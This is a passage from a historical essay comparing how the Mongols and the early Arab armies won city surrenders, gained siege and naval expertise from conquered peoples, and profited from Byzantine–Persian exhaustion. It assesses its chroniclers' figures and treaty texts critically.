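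Jalal al-Din's later career also shows that local rulers in western Iran and Azerbaijan had little reason to die for anyone. He returned from India in 1224 with a few thousand men and within about two years controlled much of that territory. The Mongol raids had left the region in disorder, so his success doesn't prove that a small army could have taken it in 1219.

The shah's empire might well have broken up without the Mongols. Two of his sons had rival claims, the best troops favoured one of them, and a civil war after his death was likely. But none of his other enemies could have conquered all of it. He had already beaten his rivals in Afghanistan, the caliph had few soldiers, and Küchlüg could barely control his own towns. An ordinary invader would probably have taken a province or two, and the governors of the rest would have become independent.

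Intelligence helped the Mongols most in choosing targets. They learned about the desert road, knew of the split between the shah and his mother, and went after him as soon as they heard that he was nearly alone. The evidence is weakest for their most famous trick, the forged letters. The Mongols had not created the divisions at the shah's court, and knowing about those divisions would have helped them much less if their separate columns had been unable to act on the news within days or weeks.

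## How cities were brought to surrender by terror or by mild terms

After Shah Muhammad fled, each Khwarazmian city had to decide alone whether to fight. The cities of Syria and Egypt had faced the same decision in the 630s and 640s, as had Babylon when it opened its gates to Alexander in 331 BC. Surrender mattered a great deal to the invaders, who were few and could not sustain many long sieges. To bring it about, the Mongols mostly tried to make cities terrified of defeat, while the Arabs mostly offered mild terms.

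### A city's choice

A simple model shows how the two methods work. Suppose a city believes it can hold out with probability p. It loses L if it resists and falls, T if it surrenders and, for simplicity, nothing if it resists successfully. Its expected loss from resisting is then (1 − p)L, and it surrenders if T is less than that.

With p = 0.4, T = 30 and L = 40, resistance costs 0.6 × 40 = 24 and surrender costs 30, so the city fights. The besieger can change its mind in several ways:

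| Besieger's action | p | T | L | Cost of surrender | Expected cost of resistance | City's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 24 | Fight |
| Threatens a massacre | 0.4 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 60 | Surrender |
| Offers milder terms | 0.4 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 24 | Surrender |
| Destroys the army that could have relieved the city | 0.1 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 36 | Surrender |

The last row makes the historical evidence hard to interpret, because most of the cities that surrendered did so after their side had lost a major battle or its ruler had fled. They might have surrendered even without massacres or generous treaties.

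### What the Mongols demanded

The Mongols often sent a Muslim in their service to ask a Muslim town to surrender. At Zarnuq, on the desert route to Bukhara, they sent Danishmand Hajib. According to Juvayni, he told the inhabitants that if they fought, the plain would soon be a sea of blood, but if they submitted, they would keep their lives and property. They submitted. The Mongols pulled down the citadel and took the young men to fight at Bukhara, but let everyone else go home.

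Even those who surrendered peacefully therefore had to give up a great deal, and whole kingdoms had to give up more. In 1267 Kublai told the ruler of Vietnam to come to court in person, send close relatives as hostages, register his population, supply troops, pay taxes and accept a Mongol overseer.

The deadline for surrender was usually the start of the fighting, not a fixed number of days. The official Chinese history of the Mongol dynasty describes a Mongol rule of killing the people of any city that had answered a demand for surrender with arrows and stones. The rule had exceptions. In 1233 the general Subutai wanted to apply it to Kaifeng, the last great city of the Jin. Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the Great Khan Ögedei, objected that land was useless without people and that Kaifeng was full of skilled craftsmen. Ögedei agreed to punish only the Jin ruling family.

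The Mongols also treated soldiers and townspeople differently. According to a passage from Juvayni in Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources*, after the fighting in Bukhara's citadel the Mongols killed every male among the Turkish defenders who was taller than the butt of a whip, and enslaved their women and small children. They spared the other inhabitants but conscripted the fit men to attack Samarkand. After eight days of fighting at Herat, in what is now Afghanistan, Chinggis Khan's son Tolui promised to spare the people if they surrendered. He kept his word to the townspeople but killed the garrison of 12,000.

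A soldier who expected the Mongols to kill him whether or not he surrendered had no reason to surrender. For him T was as large as L, so he did best to fight even if his chances were tiny. The townspeople could still save themselves by surrendering, which gave them a reason to open a gate without asking the garrison.

### Merv and Nishapur

Merv and Nishapur were two of the great cities of Khurasan that Tolui destroyed in 1221. Juvayni tells both stories in detail.

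Some of Merv's leading men had wanted to surrender. One of them, the city's chief religious authority, secretly wrote to the judge of Sarakhs, a nearby town that had already submitted to the Mongols. The governor of Merv, Mujir al-Mulk, intercepted the letter, and his officers cut the writer to pieces. His troops also seized the judge and handed him to an enemy, who killed him. In the model a city makes one decision, but in Merv anyone who argued for surrender risked being killed by his own side before the Mongols arrived. Merv's defenders also captured about sixty Mongols in a skirmish, paraded them through the streets and executed them.

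Tolui arrived in late February, spent six days studying the walls and attacked on the seventh. The defenders made two failed sorties. The next morning Mujir al-Mulk sent a religious leader to ask for mercy and, reassured by Tolui's promises, went out himself with gifts. Tolui made him list the two hundred richest citizens and tortured them for their money. The Mongols then spent four days driving the whole population out onto the plain. They kept four hundred craftsmen and some of the children, and killed everyone else. The men of Sarakhs, who were serving in Tolui's army, avenged their judge with particular cruelty.

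Nishapur submitted to Jebe and Subutai in 1220, when they were chasing the shah. The two generals told the people to pull down their walls and help any Mongols who passed, but the city soon began attacking Mongol parties. In November an arrow from the walls killed Toghachar, a son-in-law of Chinggis Khan. When Tolui arrived the following April, the city sent its chief judge to offer tribute, but Tolui refused it and detained the judge.

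Nishapur fell in about three days. Toghachar's widow entered with her escort to help kill the survivors. According to Juvayni, the army had orders to leave not even the cats and dogs alive and to level the city so that it could be ploughed. The Mongols again spared four hundred craftsmen. By refusing the offer, Tolui gave Nishapur every reason to fight to the end. He seems to have accepted this because he wanted revenge, and perhaps also to frighten other cities that had submitted and might rebel.

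### The death tolls

Juvayni reports that a respected cleric and some helpers counted the dead at Merv for thirteen days and nights and reached more than 1,300,000. Ibn al-Athir, the historian in Mosul, gives 700,000. The usual figure for Nishapur is 1,747,000. For Herat, which rebelled after its surrender and fell again in 1222, chroniclers give 1.6 to 2.4 million. The lowest figures for the three cities add up to about four million dead.

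Modern estimates of Merv's population reach at most about 500,000, and some are much lower, although many refugees had crowded into the city. Juvayni's figures also contradict each other. He gives the army 7,000 men and says each had to kill three or four hundred people, which would mean at least 2.1 million dead. The cleric's party would have had to count about seventy bodies a minute, day and night. Juvayni also says the Mongols killed another 100,000 people at Merv after a later revolt, explaining that strangers had moved there, attracted by its wealth.

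Modern historians reject these totals but accept that the massacres were enormous. Chroniclers on different sides describe them, including Juvayni, who worked for the Mongols. He may not have wanted to hide the killing, since he presented the Mongols as God's punishment and their reputation for brutality was useful to them.

### When surrendering didn't help

A threat to kill those who resist works only if those who surrender can expect to live. Suppose the Mongols raise L to 100 but also kill the people of half the cities that surrender, while T stays at 30 for the others. The expected loss from surrender is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65, compared with 60 from resistance. The city fights, although the same threat would have made it surrender if it had trusted the Mongols. With these numbers, the threat stops working once the city puts the chance of betrayal above 43 percent.

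John of Plano Carpini warned in the 1240s that the Mongols used promises to coax besieged people outside to be counted, then picked out the craftsmen and killed most of the rest. He advised Christians to fight rather than surrender.

We don't know how often the Mongols broke their word. Merv is the clearest case in Khurasan, though the Mongols may have thought the city's execution of prisoners justified it. Juvayni says they also massacred the people of Balkh, who had come out to submit, because Chinggis Khan didn't want to leave a large population behind him while the shah's son Jalal al-Din was still free. But Ibn al-Athir says the Mongols spared Balkh. If Juvayni is right, the army was too small to guard every city it had taken, so killing the inhabitants made the army safer for the moment but gave the next city less reason to trust the Mongols' promises.

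### How the news travelled

Refugees carried the stories quickly. Juvayni quotes one who escaped from Bukhara to Khurasan: "They came, they sapped, they burnt, they slew, they plundered and they departed." Ibn al-Athir drew on accounts of refugees from Merv, about 1,700 km east of his home. He also repeats a story about an unarmed Mongol who told a captive to lie down and wait while he fetched a sword. The captive waited, and the Mongol came back and killed him. Whether or not this happened, people far from the fighting evidently believed that resistance was hopeless.

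The Scholar's Stage blog post *ISIS, the Mongols, and "The Return of Ancient Challenges"* quotes a popular version of the theory from the military writer Gary Anderson, who claims that Chinggis Khan massacred the first cities he reached in any region and then had to besiege very few because of his reputation. The Khwarazmian war doesn't fit this claim well. The Mongols spared most of the townspeople at Bukhara and many at Samarkand, the first great cities they took. They carried out the worst massacres a year or more later, largely in places that had resisted or rebelled. They also had to besiege a great many cities.

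Terror didn't keep cities obedient for long either. Even Merv revolted within a year of its massacre. Herat rebelled after news spread of Jalal al-Din's victory at Parwan, which made the Mongols look beatable. In the model, such news raises p, and with L = 100 and T = 30 a city should fight again once it puts its chances above 70 percent.

The theory fits southern China better. In late 1275 the Mongols stormed Changzhou, which had fought hard, and slaughtered its people. Nearby Suzhou surrendered almost at once, and the Song court at Hangzhou gave up within a few months. But the Song had already lost their main army that spring, so fear was not the only reason for the surrender.

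### What the Arabs offered

Arab commanders usually promised a city safety in return for a tax. They called the promise *aman*, and the tax on non-Muslims became known as *jizya*. Medieval Arabic histories preserve the terms of many such treaties.

At Damascus, Khalid ibn al-Walid promised to protect the inhabitants' lives, property and churches. He also agreed to leave the city walls standing and not to lodge Muslims in people's houses, as long as the inhabitants paid. At Jerusalem, the caliph Umar guaranteed lives, property, churches and crosses. He promised not to force anyone to change religion and to let Byzantine soldiers leave safely. The treaty for Egypt gave similar guarantees and reduced the payment in years when the Nile flood was poor.

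The treaty of Tudmir, from the invasion of Spain, is one of the most detailed surrender treaties. In 713 Theodemir, a Visigothic lord whom the Arabs called Tudmir, surrendered seven towns in the southeast and stayed in charge of them. The Muslims promised not to kill or enslave his people, separate them from their families or burn their churches. In return, he agreed not to shelter runaways or enemies, or hide news of enemies. Each free person owed one dinar (a gold coin) a year, along with fixed measures of wheat, barley, grape juice, vinegar, honey and oil, and each slave owed half as much.

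In *The Roots and Authenticity of the Surrender Agreements in the Seventh Century*, Levy-Rubin (2012) finds that the terms of surrender differed by region. In Syria, Egypt and Mesopotamia, cities mostly had to accept Muslim rule and pay. In Iran and the Caucasus, local rulers often kept their position but also had to provide troops, guides and hospitality, or look after roads and bridges. When Marwarudh in northeastern Iran surrendered in 652 after a revolt, its governor proposed the terms himself. He would pay 60,000 dirhams a year and keep his title and his family's lands, and his household would pay no tribute. The Muslim commander agreed, on condition that the governor's heavy cavalry fought for him.

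Most of these people had already paid taxes to Byzantium or Persia, so T was often only the difference between the old tax and the new one, plus the humiliation of foreign rule. The people of al-Hira in Iraq owed 190,000 dirhams a year, but if the Muslims failed to defend them, they could stop paying until the Muslims did.

Soldiers could get good terms too. John of Nikiu, an Egyptian bishop writing in the late seventh century, says that when Alexandria surrendered in 641, the Byzantine army had eleven months to sail away with its possessions and gave hostages in the meantime. The garrison therefore had much less reason to fight to the death than the soldiers in Bukhara's citadel.

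### Are the treaties genuine?

The Arabic texts of the treaties come almost entirely from the later histories, and no original survives. Those historians' interest in legal precedents matters especially here, because a town that had surrendered by treaty could claim fixed taxes and the right to keep its churches, while the government could ask for more from a town the Muslims had taken by force. Chase Robinson's *Empire and Elites* reads the conquest stories partly as evidence of later competition between local and imperial elites.

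The German historian Albrecht Noth also showed how much the storytellers borrowed from each other. *The Early Arabic Historical Tradition* (Noth 1994) lists the conquest of cities among the stock motifs that they moved from one place to another. Noth thought the treaties were based on real documents, but that the people who passed them on had sometimes changed them. He suspected, for example, that the clauses against insulting or hitting Muslims were later additions. He saw no sure way to tell a genuine text from a forgery without an original.

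In reply to scholars who thought the treaties too elaborate for conquerors fresh from the desert, Levy-Rubin argues that the defeated had centuries of practice in writing such documents. When Byzantium and Persia made peace in 562, officials drew up the treaty in Greek and Persian, compared the translations and sealed the originals. Cities also regularly negotiated their own surrenders. Edessa in northern Mesopotamia bought off a Persian king in 544 with a written agreement. In the early seventh century, its people surrendered to another Persian army after asking for an oath that the army would not destroy the city. Levy-Rubin thinks that *aman* translates the Greek *pistis*, the pledge of good faith that a surrendering city asked for.

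This is a good answer to the claim that such treaties were impossible in the 630s. It doesn't prove that the surviving texts are accurate copies, because a skilled forger would also have used the normal form. The traditions about Egypt, for example, conflict. One names three people who kept copies of the treaty made there, while another says that the conqueror of Egypt kept his treaties in a wooden box and that none of them was from Egypt.

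Levy-Rubin also cites a letter from 758 that archaeologists found in Egyptian Nubia. In it, the Muslim governor of Egypt reminds the Nubian king of a treaty that several historians had considered a later invention. Around 800, the Christians of Damascus showed a Muslim judge their agreement with Khalid, and he ordered the Muslims who had seized their churches to return them or pay compensation. Officials clearly took such documents seriously by then, but both cases date from more than a century after the conquest.

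Christian writers, who didn't depend on the Arabic histories, give better evidence of these agreements. Sebeos, the Armenian bishop, wrote within about thirty years of the events that the people of Jerusalem asked the Arabs for an oath and then submitted. John of Nikiu reports that the terms for Alexandria included a promise not to seize churches. A Latin chronicle written in Spain in 754 mentions Theodemir's pact. From these accounts we can trust that the conquerors made such agreements, though not that every clause is accurate.

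### Cities that fought

Archaeologists have found few layers of ash and rubble in Syria and Palestine that they can link to the Arab conquest. At Khirbet al-Samra in Jordan, Christians were laying new mosaic floors in their churches during the conquest. This fits with negotiated surrenders, which Donner's *Muhammad and the Believers* also supports. But an army can storm a city and kill many of its people without burning it down, and excavators often can't date a burnt layer closely enough to tell whether the Persians caused it in the 610s or the Arabs in the 630s.

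Some cities resisted. Caesarea, on the coast of Palestine, could get supplies by sea and held out until 640 or 641. The Muslims then stormed it and took thousands of captives. The fortress of Babylon, near modern Cairo, withstood a siege of several months. A Syriac chronicle written in southwestern Iran around 660 says that the city of Shushtar fought for two years, until some men inside showed the Arabs a way in, in exchange for a share of the plunder. The Arabs killed many people there, including a bishop and other clergy.

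John of Nikiu also describes a massacre in his own city. Its commander had fled and the Muslims met no soldiers there, but they killed everyone they found in the streets and churches. John says panic spread through Egypt and people fled to Alexandria. Arab armies therefore also frightened cities into surrendering, though they relied on terror less than the Mongols did.

### Did Christians welcome the invaders?

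Many Christians in Egypt and Syria rejected the Council of Chalcedon, which had declared in 451 that Christ had two natures, one human and one divine. The Byzantine emperors supported the council and at times persecuted its opponents. Historians long argued that these Christians welcomed the Arabs as liberators, or at least refused to fight for the emperor.

John of Nikiu, who was one of them, provides some support for this. He reports that people blamed the Byzantine defeat on the emperor Heraclius and on Cyrus, the patriarch who had persecuted them. He also says that some Egyptians helped the Muslims, and that Benjamin, the anti-Chalcedonian patriarch, could return to Alexandria after thirteen years in hiding. But John also hated the conquerors. He thought they treated the Egyptians worse than Pharaoh had treated Israel, and he condemned the Egyptians who joined them.

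Sebeos's Armenian church also came to reject the council, but he compared the Arabs to the most terrible of the beasts in the Book of Daniel. He describes how they stormed the Armenian city of Dvin and carried off 35,000 captives. When the Armenian leader Theodore Rshtuni made a treaty with them in the early 650s, Sebeos called it a pact with death, even though the terms were very good and included several years without tribute. The best-known statements that God had sent the Arabs to free Christians from Byzantium come from Syriac historians who wrote after their churches had lived under Muslim rule for generations.

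Some historians have also described the Jews as allies of the invaders. Astren (2009), in *Re-reading the Arabic sources*, points out that scholars have based their accounts of Jewish history in this period on a few reports, mostly in Arabic.

Supporters of Chalcedon surrendered as well. Their patriarch, Sophronius, led the church in Jerusalem when the city submitted, and Cyrus himself negotiated the surrender of Alexandria. Resentment of Byzantium may have made some people less willing to fight, but military prospects better explain which cities held out. Inland cities that could expect no relief mostly gave in quickly, while ports such as Caesarea and Tripoli, which ships could supply, held out for years. Alexandria, the main exception, had strong walls and an open harbour, and historians still disagree about why Cyrus gave it up.

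## Engineers, ships and soldiers taken from the conquered

The Mongols had to starve or storm any city that refused to surrender, and at first they were bad at both. In 1209 they besieged the capital of Western Xia and tried to flood it by diverting the Yellow River, but their dyke burst and flooded their own camp. The king made peace soon afterwards, though his walls had held. The Jin capital gave in only in 1215, after a long blockade had starved it. By 1273 a Mongol army was battering a Chinese fortress with siege engines designed and built by foreigners, of a kind the defenders had never faced.

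### Chinese crews and prisoners at the walls

The Mongols' first teachers were Chinese, and many Jin officers and soldiers changed sides. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, a Chinese officer named Chang Pa-tu was already in charge of the Mongols' siege engines in 1211. His successor commanded both the engines and the navy. Muqali, the general Chinggis Khan had left in China, commanded far more Chinese soldiers than Mongols when he died in 1223.

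The main engine was the traction trebuchet, a long beam on a pivot with a sling at one end and ropes at the other. A crew pulled the ropes together to swing the beam up and throw a stone. An essay in the Russian collection *Тахиййат* quotes a rule that every Mongol soldier had to own ropes for hauling engines of war, and interprets these as the ropes of traction trebuchets. If so, any Mongol soldier could help operate one, although the best engines had Chinese builders and crews.

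Chinggis Khan reportedly took ten thousand such artillerymen to Central Asia in 1219. The figure is probably much too high, since it comes from Juzjani, whose total for the whole invading army is impossible. At Kaifeng in 1232, Subutai's crews threw quarters of millstones that smashed the battlements and watchtowers, as Henry Yule recounts in his notes to *The Book of Ser Marco Polo*. The defenders fought off the assault with iron bombs full of gunpowder. Kaifeng surrendered the next year, when its people were hungry and its emperor had abandoned the city.

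Sieges also need many labourers to fill ditches, carry stones and push machines up to the walls under fire. The Mongols used prisoners for this. The men they took from Bukhara to Samarkand were part of such a levy, which Persian writers called a *hashar*. Juvayni describes 50,000 conscripts working for 20,000 Mongols at Khujand, on the Syr Darya. The Mongols grouped the conscripts in tens and hundreds, like their own soldiers, and made them carry rocks from the mountains to build a causeway towards an island fort. The numbers are doubtful, but the method appears in accounts from China as well as Iran.

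The levy saved Mongol lives, and defenders may have hesitated to shoot at their neighbours. A captured city also supplied workers for the attack on the next. The craftsmen the Mongols spared at Merv and Nishapur were valuable for the same reason.

By the time of the Song war, most of the fighting men were Chinese too. *Тахиййат* gives Möngke 66 units of 10,000 drawn from northern China and its neighbours, and Kublai 80. Kublai's units would total 800,000 men at full strength, but such units often had only 3,000 to 7,000, which would make 240,000 to 560,000. Even the lower total is more than twice the size of Chinggis Khan's whole army.

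The siege skills the Mongols learned in China and Khwarazm worked well further west. Most Russian towns had defences of earth and timber, and Hungary had similar works, which one Hungarian scholar dismissed as "mudpies". Stone defences were harder to take. At Esztergom in Hungary, the Mongols set up about thirty siege engines early in 1242 and took the town, but the citadel held out.

### A thousand households for Hülegü

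In 1252 Möngke gave his brother Hülegü the task of conquering the Middle East. Juvayni says that Möngke sent to China for a thousand households of catapult crews and throwers of naphtha, a petroleum liquid that armies in the Middle East used to start fires. Juvayni also claims that these men could shoot a stone through the eye of a needle. Later Persian writers add crossbowmen and other specialists to the list.

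Juvayni was on Hülegü's staff for part of the campaign, so he probably saw these people at work, though a thousand is a suspiciously round number. The word "households" indicates that the Mongols were moving families permanently. Sons in such families normally inherited their fathers' trade, so the army would still have artillerymen after the first ones died.

The Chinese craftsmen faced their first big test at Maymun Diz, a mountain castle of the Nizari Ismailis, the Shi'i sect that Europeans called the Assassins. According to Juvayni, when nothing else would reach the defenders, the craftsmen used an "ox bow" with a range of 2,500 paces, and its "meteoric shafts" burnt many of them. The castle surrendered in November 1256.

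### The dispute over gunpowder

Historians agree that the Mongols used gunpowder in East Asia but disagree about whether Hülegü's Chinese crews brought it west. In *The Mongol Empire* (2013), Stephen Haw uses Chinese sources to argue that China had a range of gunpowder weapons by the early eleventh century, and quite probably true guns by 1200. If he is right, it would be odd if Chinese artillerymen had gone west without gunpowder fifty years later.

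*An Enquiry into Gunpowder Weapons Used by Hülegü in the Middle East* (Oğuz 2023) makes the fullest recent case for gunpowder at Maymun Diz. An eleventh-century Chinese military manual describes a huge three-bow crossbow, also called the "eight-oxen crossbow", whose arrows could carry gunpowder. The Persian scholar Shirazi describes a three-bow weapon in Hülegü's army, with arrows about a metre long wrapped in horse or ox hide. These descriptions match Juvayni's "ox bow" well, so it is very likely that there was a Chinese crossbow at the siege.

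Haw thinks "meteoric shafts" translates a Chinese term for arrows with rockets attached. In his reconstruction, the crew lit a fuse before shooting, which burned down in flight and set off the rocket, pushing the arrow farther. This would explain the extraordinary range. Smith, the historian of Mongol logistics, had suggested something similar. He wrote that if Juvayni's "pace" was really a foot, the range was about half a mile (800 m). He estimated that the bow accounted for some 420 m and a rocket for another 400 to 500 m.

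Timothy May, a leading historian of the Mongol army, rejects this. He thinks the Mongols used gunpowder only in East Asia. The burning defenders may be a literary flourish, he argues, and if they did burn, ordinary naphtha could have been the cause. Oğuz replies that the hide must have protected the shafts from fire, and that another historian, Mustawfi, also mentions arrowheads carrying fire. This is a fair answer to the idea that Juvayni made up the flames, but it doesn't rule out naphtha.

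Oğuz's other arguments are weaker. Mustawfi writes that the arrows carried "blue poison" weighing more than 600 dirams, or about 1.2 kg. Oğuz takes this to be black powder, partly because the diram was defined by a number of barley grains, which suggests to him a substance made of particles. But such a unit can also be used for liquids, and Mustawfi was writing some eighty years after the siege. Oğuz also accepts a Chinese report of crossbows that reached about 1,500 m in trials. If that report is correct, a shot of 800 m needed no rocket, and if it is exaggerated, Juvayni's figure may be too.

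Peter Jackson and Iqtidar Alam Khan also believe that the Mongols used gunpowder in the Middle East. By the 1280s the Syrian writer Hasan al-Rammah was calling rockets "Chinese arrows", so the knowledge had certainly arrived from the east by then, by one route or another. Hülegü's crews seem more likely than not to have had some gunpowder, probably as an incendiary, but the idea that they had rockets is a guess. Neither would have decided the war, since the Ismaili leader had been negotiating his surrender for months and Hülegü's army had surrounded him.

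### Muslim engineers at Xiangyang

The most famous borrowing went in the opposite direction. The cities of Xiangyang and Fancheng faced each other across the Han river and blocked the way to the Yangtze and the Song heartland. Kublai's army besieged them from 1268 to 1273.

Horsemen could not stop boats from supplying the cities. Liu Zheng, a general who had deserted the Song, helped the Mongols build a river fleet with Chinese shipwrights and crews. In 1271 they blocked the river with ships and a chain. A Song flotilla of about a hundred paddle boats still fought its way through by night, but it was the last large convoy to arrive.

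In the same year a Uighur general in the besieging army, Ariq Qaya, advised Kublai to send for western engineers whose machines could throw 150-pound stones. Kublai asked his nephew Abaqa, who ruled Mongol Persia, and Abaqa sent two men, Ala al-Din and Ismail. They travelled to China with their families along the yam, the Mongol network of relay stations. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, Ala al-Din came from Mayyafariqin, a city in what is now southeastern Turkey that the Mongols had starved into defeat in 1260.

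Their engine was almost certainly the counterweight trebuchet, which used a heavy falling box instead of a hauling crew to swing the beam up. Yule concluded this because the old Chinese pictures of trebuchets he studied all show men pulling ropes. According to the University of Washington, the largest Chinese machines needed 250 men to throw 125 pounds (57 kg) about 85 yards, while ten men could work the new type with stones of up to 200 pounds (91 kg). This raised the weight thrown per man from half a pound to as much as twenty pounds, but a counterweight takes much longer to reset than a rope team takes to pull again.

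Fancheng fell first, early in 1273, and the Mongols massacred its people. Ismail then set up a siege engine at the southeast corner of Xiangyang. According to a Chinese account, the noise shook heaven and earth and the stone broke everything it hit. The commander, Lü Wenhuan, surrendered soon afterwards.

Marco Polo's book credits his own family, but the Polos did not reach Kublai's court until about two years after the siege. *Sino-Western Contacts* (1966) cites the engineers' Muslim names as a further reason to reject the story. It says they came from Baghdad, while the Persian historian Rashid al-Din names a different engineer, from Damascus or Baalbek, whose three sons built seven great engines. The sources agree that the engineers came from the west but disagree on who they were.

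The trebuchets probably ended a siege that the Mongols were already winning. Xiangyang had been under attack for about five years, the blockade had cut off its supplies, and its twin city had just fallen. Lü's surrender may have helped the Mongols more than the trebuchets did. He joined them and guided their advance down the Yangtze. Several of the Song commanders there were his relatives or former subordinates, and he persuaded many of them to surrender.

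### Tyre, Persian horsemen and the Arab fleet

Alexander had the same trouble with water at Tyre in 332 BC. The city stood on an island about half a mile offshore. He had good catapults, thanks to his father Philip, but he had disbanded most of his fleet two years earlier. When he began building a causeway, the Tyrians sent a fire ship against it and burned his siege towers.

Alexander then went to Sidon to collect ships. The Persian navy consisted largely of squadrons from the ports of Phoenicia and Cyprus. He had taken Byblos, Aradus and Sidon after his victory at Issus, and when crews from those cities heard that he held their homes, they left the Persians and joined him. According to Arrian, about 80 Phoenician ships came over, then about 120 from Cyprus, with some two dozen from elsewhere, including only one from Macedon, a fifty-oared galley.

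The new fleet shut the Tyrians in their harbours and let Alexander mount rams and catapults on ships and test the walls all the way round. Engineers from Cyprus and Phoenicia helped build the engines. His men finally broke in through a breach on the seaward side. He then shipped the engines down the coast and used them to take Gaza.

The early Muslims gained specialists in the same way. Al-Tabari, a historian of the early tenth century, reports that a Persian landowner named Shirzad built twenty siege engines for the attack on Ctesiphon. A few years later a Persian cavalry officer named Siyah offered to join the Muslims if his men received the highest stipends, could choose which Arab tribe to join, and would not have to fight in wars between Arabs. The caliph Umar agreed, and they joined. Siyah is then supposed to have taken a fortress by lying outside its gate in Persian uniform, covered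 in blood, until the garrison came out to help him. That story may be a legend, but the cavalrymen did exist, and their descendants lived in Basra for generations.

The Arabs started with almost no navy. Umar reportedly refused to let Mu'awiya, his governor in Syria, attack Cyprus, because he distrusted the sea. His successor Uthman allowed it, and in 649 Mu'awiya invaded the island with ships from Syria and Egypt. The sailors were mostly local Christians, who had served Byzantium until recently. In about 655 the fleet beat the Byzantine navy, commanded by the emperor, off the coast of Lycia in southern Anatolia.

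Papyri from the Egyptian village of Aphrodito show how the system worked by the early eighth century. The governor wrote to the district's administrator demanding sailors, carpenters, nails, rope and bread for the yearly raids, and pressed him when they were late. These letters are much better evidence than the stories about Siyah, because the officials who ran the fleet wrote them at the time.

### Where borrowed skill failed

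The sailors did not share their masters' cause. The Byzantine chronicler Theophanes says that while Mu'awiya was preparing his fleet in the 650s, two Christian brothers in Tripoli freed the Byzantine prisoners there, burned the ships and escaped by sea.

This weakness did far more harm at Constantinople. In 717 an Arab army besieged the city by land while a large fleet tried to close the straits. The Byzantines burned many of the ships with Greek fire, a liquid sprayed from tubes. According to Theophanes, its inventor, Kallinikos, was a refugee from Syria, so conquest had driven this skill to the enemy. The besiegers went hungry through a very hard winter. In spring two new fleets arrived from Egypt and North Africa, but many of their Christian crewmen rowed to the city in the ships' boats and told the emperor where the fleets lay. He sent his fire ships to destroy the fleets. The Bulgars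 attacked the Arab army on land, and it withdrew in August 718.

The Mongols failed in Japan for partly different reasons. In 1274 Kublai sent a fleet that Koreans had built within months. Its army landed in Hakata Bay but re-embarked after a short fight. For the second attempt, in 1281, he added a much larger fleet from southern China, with many former Song soldiers aboard. The traditional total of 140,000 men is probably too high. By then the Japanese had built a stone wall along the bay, which kept the invaders from landing horses in large numbers. The invaders spent weeks on ships and small islands until a typhoon wrecked the fleet in August.

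Divers have found ceramic bombs among the wrecks, so the invaders had explosives that the Japanese lacked. But their cavalry could not manoeuvre, and they never held enough of Japan to live off the land or conscript Japanese prisoners. The storm was bad luck, though the fleet took a large risk by staying off that coast in typhoon season.

Rulers could also lose skills by replacing the people who had them. In 1280 a store of gunpowder blew up at Yangzhou, reportedly killing about a hundred guards. According to a Chinese account, the authorities had dismissed the experienced southern workers for embezzlement and hired northerners who knew nothing about chemicals. The new workers were grinding sulphur when it caught fire.

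### When the conquerors had the better equipment

Borrowing mostly let the conquerors match their enemies' technology. Alexander's ships at Tyre were the same kind as the Tyrians', and he won because he had more. The Arabs fought Byzantium at sea with Byzantine methods, and by 717 the Byzantines had a better weapon, Greek fire. The conquerors could have grown by absorbing the defeated even if their weapons had not improved.

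In their later campaigns, the Mongols did have technological superiority in the narrow sense. The Ismailis at Maymun Diz had no weapon to match the Mongols' Chinese crossbows, and at Xiangyang the Mongols had a better trebuchet than the Song. "Without technological superiority" therefore describes the Mongols of 1211 much better than those of 1273.

The superiority was narrow and did not last. The official history of the Song reports that frontier towns were already building Muslim trebuchets in 1273, and claims that they improved the design. Muslim merchants had lived in Song ports for generations, so the Song could probably have found such engineers before Kublai did. He got them first because a general at the siege knew what to ask for and a relative in Persia could order them to go.

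## War and plague in Byzantium and Persia before the Arab invasions

The Mongols needed more than forty years, a river fleet and foreign engineers to beat the Song. The first Muslim armies had few siege engines and almost no navy, yet they took Syria, Iraq and Egypt from two great empires in about eight years. Many historians attribute this to the weakness of those empires. Byzantium and Persia had fought each other for a quarter of a century until 628, and bubonic plague had kept returning to the region since 541.

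### The war of 602 to 628

In 602 an officer named Phocas killed the Byzantine emperor Maurice and took his place. The Persian king, Khosrow II, owed his throne to Maurice and used the murder as a reason to invade. The Byzantines were soon fighting a civil war as well, which Heraclius won in 610. Their frontier fortresses in Mesopotamia fell one after another. Persian armies took Damascus in 613 and Jerusalem in 614. By about 621 they held Egypt, which had fed Constantinople.

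In 626 the Avars, a nomadic people who ruled the Hungarian plain, besieged Constantinople from the European side while a Persian army under Shahrbaraz waited across the Bosporus. Byzantine ships kept the Persians from crossing, and the Avars gave up after about ten days. Heraclius was campaigning in Armenia and the Caucasus, where he had allied with the Western Turks. Late in 627 he marched south into Iraq, beat a Persian army near Nineveh and plundered one of Khosrow's palaces.

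Khosrow's nobles deposed him in February 628. His son Kavad II had his father and most of his brothers killed, made peace with Heraclius and died within months, probably of plague. Shahrbaraz murdered the next king, the child Ardashir III, in 630 and ruled for forty days before nobles killed him too. Two of Khosrow's daughters then held the throne briefly, and several men claimed it in different parts of the empire. About ten people had called themselves ruler of Persia by 632, the year Muhammad died, when the leading nobles agreed on Khosrow's young grandson, Yazdegerd III.

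### What the war had used up

Heraclius had paid for the war by halving official salaries, ending the free bread ration in Constantinople and melting down church plate for coins. Khosrow had harshly collected unpaid taxes from his subjects, and al-Tabari lists this among the charges against him in 628. Later Arabic histories also describe a great flood in Iraq at about that time, which broke the dykes and turned good farmland into marsh.

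Both sides had lost many soldiers. Theophanes claims that when Heraclius looked for men who had served in Phocas's army, he found only two. This can't be true as stated. Heraclius finished the war with experienced troops, but he could hardly afford to keep them all.

Persian soldiers left Syria and Egypt in 629, so Byzantine officials had been back for only about five years when the Muslims invaded Syria. Hardly anyone in Damascus under twenty-five could have remembered Byzantine rule from before the war. The strongest fortresses of both empires stood in upper Mesopotamia, where they faced each other rather than the desert.

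Byzantium and Persia had each relied on Arab allies to guard the desert edge in return for subsidies and titles. Byzantium's allies were the Ghassanids, and Persia's were the Lakhmid kings of al-Hira. Both empires damaged these alliances before the war had exhausted either of them. The Byzantines arrested the Ghassanid leader in the early 580s and split up his command. Khosrow killed the last important king of al-Hira around 602 and later put a Persian official in charge there. Within a few years, Arab tribesmen beat a Persian force at Dhu Qar in southern Iraq.

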